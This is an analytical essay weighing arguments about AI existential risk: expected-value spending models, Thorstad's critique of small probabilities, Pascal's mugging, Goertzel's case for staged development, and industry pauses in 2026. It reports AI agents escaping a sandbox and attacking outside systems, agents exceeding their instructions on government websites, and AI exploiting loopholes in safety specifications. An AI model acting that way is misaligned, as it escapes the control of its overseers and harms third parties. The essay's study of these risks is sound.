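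The argument is valid, and it doesn't need all of its premises. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is inevitable can still accept the 1 percent and go on to the next step, and the gradual loss of power is an additional route to the same conclusion. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, where the 1 percent is easy to misread. It is the chance of building something we can't be sure of surviving, not the chance of extinction. If the chance of building it within a decade is 1 percent, and the chance that it then kills everyone is 10 percent, the chance of extinction by this route is 1 in 1,000.

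In the comments on Chappell's post, a reader called fergusq disputed even the first 1 percent. Fergusq argued that any one of the possible decades has far less than a 1 percent chance of being the one when superintelligence arrives, and saw little evidence that this decade is different. Current language models, in fergusq's view, lack abilities that general intelligence would need, and most of the ideas behind them are old. Fergusq also recalled that Ada Lovelace was already warning in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

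Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows extraordinary progress, and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a random decade. Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have thought rapid progress more likely than usual while still being 99 percent sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that fergusq's position requires great confidence that current methods are on the wrong path. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving within a decade if current methods are on the right path, and no chance if they are not. The total chance is below 1 percent only if one is more than 95 percent sure that they are not. AI has advanced a good deal since that exchange in January 2026, which makes such certainty harder to defend.

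Fergusq's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that even if the chance were 1 percent, we can't do research on a technology that doesn't exist yet, so most safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. But his conclusion calls for precautions, and whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how much it reduces the risk.

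### What a precaution is worth

In symbols, with d for the drop in the probability of disaster, L for the size of the loss and C for the cost, the expected-value rule from the first section is that a precaution is worth taking when

d × L > C.

If a country of 100 million people values each life at $10 million, about the figure US government agencies use, the loss of everyone would count as $1,000 trillion. A precaution that costs $1 trillion would then be worth its cost only if it lowered the probability of that disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points.

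| Risk before | Risk after | d, in percentage points | d × L | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 | $2 trillion | Yes |
| 10% | 9.95% | 0.05 | $0.5 trillion | No |
| 0.05% | 0% | 0.05 | $0.5 trillion | No |

The country should buy the precaution against the 1 percent risk, not the one against the 10 percent risk. The size of the risk still matters because d cannot exceed it. If the risk were 0.05 percent, even perfect protection would cost too much. The value of d can even be negative. If the country paid for a national ban that only moved the research to a less careful country, disaster would become more likely. C must also include what people lose by getting the benefits of AI later.

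In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones does this calculation for the United States. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones adjusts for how effectively the spending reduces it.

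In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This leaves out future generations. When Jones adds one the size of today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent of output a year.

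These sums are enormous, but changing a single assumption can reduce them to zero. In the main scenario, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If spending is five times less effective, it buys only about 60 cents' worth, and the best policy is to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of national output but was zero in a third of them. That average depends on the ranges he chose. He treated every level of effectiveness from zero to 99 percent as equally likely, so in about half of the simulations, spending a year's national output would remove at least half of the removable risk. He had no data on what safety spending achieves and did not claim to have any.

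In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even if that risk is only around 1 percent. They attribute estimates this low to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. They infer that the world underinvests in AI safety on a "colossal" scale. But they compare a risky future with one where a good outcome is certain, so their figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely. To draw conclusions about actual spending, they must also assume that money spent on safety research would remove a reasonable share of the risk.

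The formula gives more support to the other half of Chappell's conclusion, that we should investigate further. Suppose the country in the table thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a $1 trillion precaution would lower the risk by half a percentage point, and a 90 percent chance that it would do nothing. The precaution is worth $0.5 trillion on average, which is less than it costs, so the country should not buy it without knowing more. Now suppose that $1 billion of research would show whether it works. In the one case in ten where it does, the country gains $5 trillion of safety for $1 trillion. Averaged over all ten cases, the research brings a net gain of about $400 billion. One can therefore consistently think that a precaution is a bad buy today and that research into it is a very good one. Fergusq could reply that research can't show whether a precaution works before the technology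 exists, but that is a much stronger claim than saying nobody knows yet.

### Thorstad's objection

Calculations like these start from a probability, and Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues that people too often choose one without support. He mainly criticizes longtermism, roughly the view that the most important thing about many of our choices is their effect on the very distant future. He thinks the case for it rests on claims that are implausible to begin with and poorly supported, above all the time of perils hypothesis. This is the idea that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now and will stay high for a few centuries, but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives that long.

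Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had shown why longtermists need this hypothesis. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, and that every century brings the same risk r of extinction. Surviving the present century then brings the value of this century plus that of all the later ones we can expect, which adds up to v/r. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it by f × r. The action is therefore worth

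f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. That is a great deal, but not the astronomical value that longtermists claim, because if humanity survives this century, it is just as likely to go extinct in each later one. The value would be astronomical only if later centuries were much safer than this one.

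Thorstad complains that when he says there is little evidence for the time of perils, longtermists reply that they don't need much. With so many future lives at stake, they say, a "nontrivial" probability such as 1 percent is enough. Thorstad answers that we can name endless rival scenarios. Perhaps everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, or a dictator called Carol will torture all living things for a very long time. These scenarios are implausible, and nobody gives each of them 1 percent and adds up the results. The only way to show that the time of perils is more plausible is to argue for it.

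A probability of 1 percent is not a cautious starting point either. Countless detailed stories about the distant future exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, and most of those probabilities must be tiny. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce the largest values are very detailed. They typically put the risk at 10 to 20 percent this century, assume it falls by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and then keep it there without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to give that combination of claims a probability of 1 percent rather than one in a hundred thousand, or far less.

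He also objects that longtermists make this move repeatedly, about the size of the future population, the right theory of decision-making and our moral duties. Each time, the value they can claim shrinks. Two discounts to 1 percent leave one part in ten thousand of the original value, and four leave one in a hundred million. Some philosophers and mathematicians would ignore probabilities that small. Condorcet set the limit at about 1 in 100,000 and Borel at 1 in a million. Bradley Monton's more recent limit is 5 in 10<sup>16</sup>, and eight discounts to 1 percent would fall below it.

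### Chappell's reply

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, an essay Thorstad quotes, Chappell (2025) argues that we can't show the expected stakes to be low by showing that the actual stakes are very probably low. Suppose we are 99 percent confident in a theory on which AI will kill nobody, and give the remaining 1 percent to a theory on which it will kill all 8 billion of us. The expected number of deaths is 80 million. More evidence for the first theory hardly changes this number unless it makes the second extremely improbable. Chappell uses the term "best model fallacy" for the mistake of calculating as if the most likely theory were true. He thinks Thorstad committed it in 2022 by treating the conclusion that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" as enough to undermine longtermism.

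In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell said that Thorstad had misread him, and that he had used the 1 percent to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. He added that reasonable people start from different views of what is plausible, and that it is "just stacking the deck" to treat one's own starting point as justified by default and the other person's as unjustified until they produce an extensive argument. He also thought the carols far less credible than the time of perils. Mathers gave a good reason for that, which is that people want to survive and will keep trying to make the world safer, but nobody is working towards an eternity of carols.

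Thorstad replied that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive" so that readers could judge for themselves how weak those arguments were. He urged Chappell to argue directly about the probabilities.

Chappell is right that "probably false" was a poor reason to reject an argument that needs only a small probability. But his point matters only if someone has shown that the alarming theory deserves a probability of 1 percent rather than one in a hundred million, and he accepts that people may sincerely put it that low. Another commenter got him to qualify the point further, because expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, and other outcomes could outweigh even an extreme one. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe is therefore a reason for caution, but it still has to be weighed against reasons on the other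 side, such as the lives that better AI might save.

### How much of the objection applies to AI

Thorstad thinks longtermists have not adequately supported the claim that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near future and that we can reduce it. But the case for precautions against AI need not rely on the distant future. Lowering the chance of human extinction from 1 percent to half a percent would save 40 million people in expectation, counting only those alive today, even if humanity were bound to die out in the following century. Shulman and Thornley make this argument for catastrophes in general in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think democratic governments cannot base their policy on longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more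 to prevent catastrophes.

Small probabilities weaken the case for caution much more when the calculation leaves out future generations. Longtermists can start from 10<sup>30</sup> or 10<sup>50</sup> future people and still have an immense number left after multiplying by 1 percent four times, while the same four discounts reduce eight billion people to 80. If someone assigns a 1 percent probability to superintelligence arriving soon, 1 percent to its being lethal if it does, and 1 percent to a given precaution preventing this, the precaution would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which might or might not justify the expense.

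Thorstad's demand for evidence applies fully to AI. The case for AI risk can meet it more easily than the Christmas carols example can, because people have given reasons for the danger. Carlsmith, for instance, derived his 5 percent from six premises that he defended one by one. Thorstad finds those reasons weak, but he is then disputing the quality of an argument rather than a number offered without one. Chappell's own post is more open to Thorstad's objection, because in it he asserts that "reasonable uncertainty" should allow at least 1 percent and gives his grounds only in his replies to fergusq.

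Uncertainty alone doesn't tell us how likely disaster is. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, mocks people who reason that because we have no idea how AI will turn out, it will be fine. It would be just as mistaken to conclude from the same ignorance that the chance of disaster must be at least 1 percent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws on economists' distinction between risk, where we know the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where we don't. The expected-value formula was made for cases like roulette, so to use it on AI we have to substitute our own degree of confidence for known odds.

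That confidence is very hard to check. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on Chappell's post, observed that if one person gives superintelligence a 2 percent chance of arriving within a decade and another gives it 0.002 percent, and it doesn't arrive, both can say they were right. Yet Jones's calculation supports spending 15.8 percent of national output if the risk of extinction is 1 percent, but nothing if it is 0.1 percent. People can still narrow the range of estimates by examining the arguments and testing existing AI systems, which is another reason the case for investigation is stronger than the case for any particular expensive precaution.

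### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes dismiss the argument as a version of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God even if we think God's existence unlikely, because believers gain infinite happiness if God exists. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs the finite pleasures a believer gives up.

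The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. There might instead be a god who sends believers to hell and sinners to heaven, or two possible gods, each of whom damns anyone who worships the other. These possibilities also have a nonzero probability and infinite stakes, so the calculation has infinities on both sides and doesn't favor either choice. Thorstad's carols adapt this objection to large but finite stakes.

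Some arguments about technology have the same form as Pascal's wager. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats the permanent ruin of humanity as an infinite harm, so that any probability of it above zero outweighs every possible benefit. The many-gods objection works well against this argument. Developing AI has some chance of ruining humanity, but so does not developing it, since a better AI might have stopped a plague or an asteroid. If both options carry an infinite expected loss, the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

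In Pascal's mugging, a modern variation, the stakes are finite. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to give you a thousand trillion happy days in return. You think the chance of this is one in a billion billion, so the offer is worth a thousandth of a day and you refuse. The stranger then promises a billion times as many days. If your estimate of the stranger's honesty doesn't change, the offer is now worth a million days, and you ought to hand over the wallet. Almost everybody agrees that something has gone wrong. One diagnosis is that the probability should fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Chappell dismisses muggers similarly, by giving their claims a vanishingly low probability.

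Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose reasoning comes close to the mugger's. The blogger takes an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people, gives it a 0.01 percent chance of being right, and concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would be worth 10<sup>28</sup> lives. The result is so large only because the estimate of future people is enormous. Nobody could tell whether an action lowers the risk by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> or raises it by the same amount.

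A 1 percent or 10 percent chance that AI kills the people now alive is a different case. The loss is finite, and nobody can raise it at will to win the argument. The probability is also in the range that people deal with every day. Thorstad quotes figures from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that put the risk of death from driving 500 miles at about 1 in a million, and it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt. A 1 percent risk is ten thousand times as large. Whether precautions are worthwhile also depends on the probability, as it should. In Jones's model, a tenfold cut in the risk makes them not worth buying. Price similarly rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

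Estimates of the risk from AI are much higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but a mugger could also claim a 10 percent chance of being honest. A high estimate answers the charge of Pascalian reasoning only if there is good reason to believe it, so defenders still need the evidence Thorstad demands. Someone who thinks the true probability is one in a trillion, and is told that the stakes oblige us to act anyway, can rightly object that this is Pascalian reasoning.

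A decision about caution also depends on how much an action would reduce the risk, which can be far less than the risk itself. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that is 80,000 expected lives saved at $12,500 each, far less than US agencies are usually willing to pay. But their figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. If the true chance were 1 in 100 million, the same money would save 80 expected lives at $12.5 million each, slightly more than those agencies usually pay.

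## The argument for learning by building

The probabilities in these calculations are mostly guesses, and Goertzel thinks the way to get better ones is to build AI systems and study them. In 2010 he suspected that the outcome of a hard takeoff would depend on many features of the AI that started it. Researchers would find out which features mattered over the following years and decades, by experimenting with early AGIs and theorising about the results. Goertzel proposed four stages:

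1. Build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study their ethics as well as their abilities.
3. Work towards a solid theory of AGI and its ethics, using both conceptual arguments and experimental data.
4. Decide collectively what to do next, in the light of that theory.

At the fourth stage, humanity might create a superhuman AI or pause because of the risks. It might also build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

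In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, wrote that he and Goertzel seemed to agree that AGI was likely this century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. But SIAI wanted a provably safe design before anyone built an advanced system, while Goertzel doubted that theory alone could produce such a design.

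Goertzel didn't set out his argument formally, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Nobody can prove an advanced AGI safe without first learning from simpler ones.
2. The simpler ones are too weak to cause a disaster that people couldn't undo.
3. Studying them will show how much stronger systems would behave.
4. People will be able to stop if the results call for it.
5. Giving up AGI, or waiting a long time for it, would cost a great deal.

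If all five are true, it is hard to see what would be wrong with going ahead in stages.

### The limits of proof

A programmer can prove that a sorting program always puts a list of numbers in order, because "in order" has an exact meaning, but "friendly to humans" does not. Goertzel thinks human values are fuzzy and always shifting, and that people grasp them mainly through practice, empathy and experience. He expects that the best way to pass them on to an AGI will be to interact with it, which makes guarantees difficult. Yudkowsky had suggested having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel called this "very science-fictional", but admitted that his own alternatives came with no guarantee either.

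Bengio is far more worried about AI than Goertzel is, but he describes much the same difficulty. Developers can't write a complete formal specification of what an AI must not do, so they give it a goal G and an approximate safety specification S, presumably in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G without violating S under any interpretation, there is no problem. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find loopholes, as corporate lawyers do. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to raise its survival rate without harming any patient. The AI could do so by refusing to admit the people most likely to die.

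Even with an exact definition of safety, someone would have to prove that a particular system meets it. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. People can still prove things about individual programs, especially ones they wrote with a proof in mind, but today's AI systems get their behaviour from training and are not written that way. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that he saw as a possible path to provable safety, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

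In their dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel had a similar dispute about reasoning in general. Goertzel objected that the mathematical arguments that probability theory is the correct way to reason assume more computing power than any real mind has. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal. That may be a good answer about reasoning, but it doesn't help much with proofs of safety. Even if an ideal system is proven safe, the approximation that engineers build may lack the feature that made the ideal safe.

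Some of Goertzel's objections rely on too strict a standard of proof. He points out that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting to eat us once humanity reaches an IQ of 333. No proof of a bridge's safety could rule them out either, yet engineers still build bridges that people can trust. Goertzel himself mentions a looser sense of "provably safe", in which safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party considers reasonable. People who want to delay AGI could also ask for strong evidence of safety instead of a proof.

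### What delay costs

Goertzel thinks refusing to build AGI would be a serious mistake, because many people die each day and advanced AI could cure diseases and greatly extend life. His short reply to those who would give up beneficial AGI over speculative concerns was "you're killing my grandma". He also suspects that human minds can't cope with the risks of their other technologies without help, and that AGI may therefore be humanity's best hope of surviving the century.

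Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more personal version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Bengio agrees that the benefits could be immense, but he would accept finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" if the extra time made AI safe. He says a breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying. His argument depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a delay would remove.

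About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

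The economist Charles Jones, who also estimated how much to spend on AI safety, has a more formal treatment of the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, society runs AI for T years and then switches it off for good. While AI is running, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance δ of extinction. A society that survives keeps the standard of living it has reached. With consumption starting at 1, and with u standing for the well-being people get from it, society should choose the T that maximises

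e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(e<sup>gT</sup>).

The first factor is the chance of surviving, which falls as T increases, and the second is how well off the survivors are. Running AI a little longer is worth the risk as long as

g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year.

Jones initially sets v, the value of life relative to consumption, at 6, which fits American estimates. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent annual chance of killing everyone. In the first year, the gain is 10 percent of consumption and the expected loss is 6 percent (1 percent × 6), so it is worth running AI. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on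 how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Annual risk of extinction | Best time to run AI | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 1% | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | 1% | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| Either | 2% | None | Unchanged | None |

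In the first row, the best policy carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Few people would vote for that, which is perhaps a reason to doubt that well-being keeps growing with wealth in this way. In the second row, society switches AI off within five years. If the annual risk is 2 percent, it should never switch AI on, because the first year would bring a loss of 12 percent and a gain of only 10 percent.

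These results consider only growth in consumption, but Goertzel's argument was about his grandmother. When Jones assumes that AI also lengthens lives, he finds that people should accept a considerably higher risk, because the gain and the loss are then both in years of life, and extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money.

The model also leaves out learning, because it treats the annual risk as fixed, so neither research nor delay can change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. If he is right, the case for delay can get stronger. In Jones's model, a society that faces a 2 percent annual risk should not use AI at all, but if researchers could first bring the risk down to 1 percent, it could enjoy the benefits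 for between 4.5 and 40 years. Goertzel and his opponents disagree about whether researchers could do that without building more powerful systems in the meantime.

### Mistakes nobody can undo

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. Suppose each new generation of AI had a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Humanity would have a 60 percent chance of getting through ten generations and a 36 percent chance of getting through twenty. Its record would also give little warning, because ten generations without a catastrophe are more likely than not even at that level of risk. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 per generation would take about 3,000 generations without a catastrophe, if that record were the only evidence.

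Engineers can also learn from smaller failures. Airlines have become safer by studying near misses and accidents that killed hundreds of people but did not threaten humanity. Goertzel's programme relies on AI development similarly producing minor, instructive failures before any fatal one. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before AI obviously matched a very bright human, so he expected researchers to have a long and fairly safe period for their experiments.

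Bengio writes that if all countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk of constructing uncontrolled AGI", and solving alignment would no longer be absolutely necessary. This rule would allow Goertzel's artificial toddlers but forbid experiments near the point where a system might escape control, so somebody would have to know where that point is. Goertzel expected to recognise it from the system's obvious intelligence, but people who fear a sudden takeoff doubt that anyone would recognise it in time.

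By 2026, AI companies could no longer assume that this point was far away. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement reporting that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that AI will then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the fairly safe period that Goertzel counted on may be ending before it has produced the solid theory he hoped for.

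The early systems must also be similar enough to the later ones that what people learn from them still applies. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation, Resolution, thinks the companies' plans for alignment might work, but as Tom Reed reports in a summary of an interview with him, all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he allows it could take ten to twenty. He wants developers to slow down now while researchers try a much wider range of theoretical and experimental approaches.

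Bengio's account of loopholes suggests one way a weak system's good behaviour could mislead. An AI that can't find a loophole in its safety specification will obey the specification, and from the outside it will look the same as an AI that sees the loophole and declines to use it. A more capable successor might find the loophole and use it, and nothing in the weaker system's record would have shown this. But if Thorstad is right that such faults shrink as systems improve, tests of weak systems could also make the danger look worse than it is.

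Amodei's argument about timing creates a difficulty for Goertzel. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He finds today's models an almost endless source of insight. But if the models of 2023 were too simple to learn much from, Goertzel's video game characters would have been too. The most useful lessons would come from systems already capable of deception and cyberattacks, so we would learn less from safer experiments. The models of 2026 might also turn out to be too simple to teach us much about a superintelligence.

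Experiments on current models are useful because they can show that a particular alignment method fails, even if success on the same test would prove little about stronger systems.

### Stopping in practice

Goertzel's fourth stage includes the option of pausing, but he wrote in the same essay that humanity was "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he is right, humanity could follow his programme, discover that the next step is too dangerous, and take it anyway. In 2026 two leading companies did stop some of their work, so there is now some evidence on this point.

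The first stop followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed computing environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. He thinks equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and he reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

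On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was slowing down its AI training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused work on training its most advanced models and shifted resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the July incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's own safety rules.

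A month later OpenAI paused again, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). During the pause, it neither trained nor evaluated its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet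 the bar".

Goertzel could fairly cite these events in his favour. Researchers built a system, it failed in a way they hadn't expected, hardly anyone suffered, and the company changed its methods. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, because the July incident showed that isolated computing environments weren't enough to contain them. OpenAI has also removed live internet access from its most advanced training and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

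But these experiments were meant to stay inside the laboratory, and they didn't. Goertzel's second premise is about systems too weak to do lasting harm, and in July, when containment failed, the harm stayed small mainly because the agents' abilities were limited. By September, another model had reached the internet. The new safeguards may well be better, but OpenAI doesn't expect them to settle the matter. It concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

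No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) The company wanted to make the numbers that make up the model harder to steal, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

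Amodei also proposed that after training a significantly more capable model, companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would add, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

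| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
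| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

The delays are short because research continues. While a new model waits, the company keeps using its previous one, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving their methods during the six weeks before pretraining begins. On these figures, even a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model is right. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high and thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

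That figure also measures something Anthropic wasn't mainly trying to achieve. If the company's engineers spend the six weeks making the next model harder to steal and better aligned, the benefit doesn't depend on when dangerous capabilities arrive. A three-day delay could also be worthwhile even if it reduced risk only slightly. If AI would prevent every death in the world, about 500,000 people would die because of the delay, but it would make up for this if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points.

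Critics want AI development to stop, rather than just slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be proposing 50 kilometres an hour, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver needs to stop. Slowing down helps a driver who can see further than the car's stopping distance, so how well the comparison supports stopping depends on how much warning a dangerous AI system would give. The incidents of 2026 gave some warning, but nobody knows whether the next ones will.

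Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Both therefore think that what one country can safely do depends on its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* makes the same point about companies, and adds that the world doesn't yet have the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue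 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. Later that month President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Goertzel was therefore wrong if he meant that nobody would ever stop voluntarily. OpenAI stopped its most important work for eleven days, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of a narrow lead, although no incident had forced it to. But both companies planned to continue, and neither has had to choose between its safety standards and its competitive position for more than a few weeks. Goertzel's programme might require a pause of years if the theory expected at its third stage was alarming or never appeared.

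It also matters who decides. Goertzel wanted humanity to choose the next step collectively, but in 2026 each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't easily check such a promise unless the company says beforehand what evidence would change its mind. OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability is closer to what Goertzel's fourth stage needs, because it was set before Astra came near it, but OpenAI wrote the threshold itself and can change it.

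## The argument that the danger has not been shown

Even a short pause in AI development has drawbacks, and sceptics think nobody has given a good enough reason to accept them. They argue that the case for catastrophe rests on a confused idea of intelligence and on claims that nobody can check, though many of them accept that AI does harm.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long warned about AI, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks formal debates reward put-downs more than truth. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

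Pinker's main objection is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

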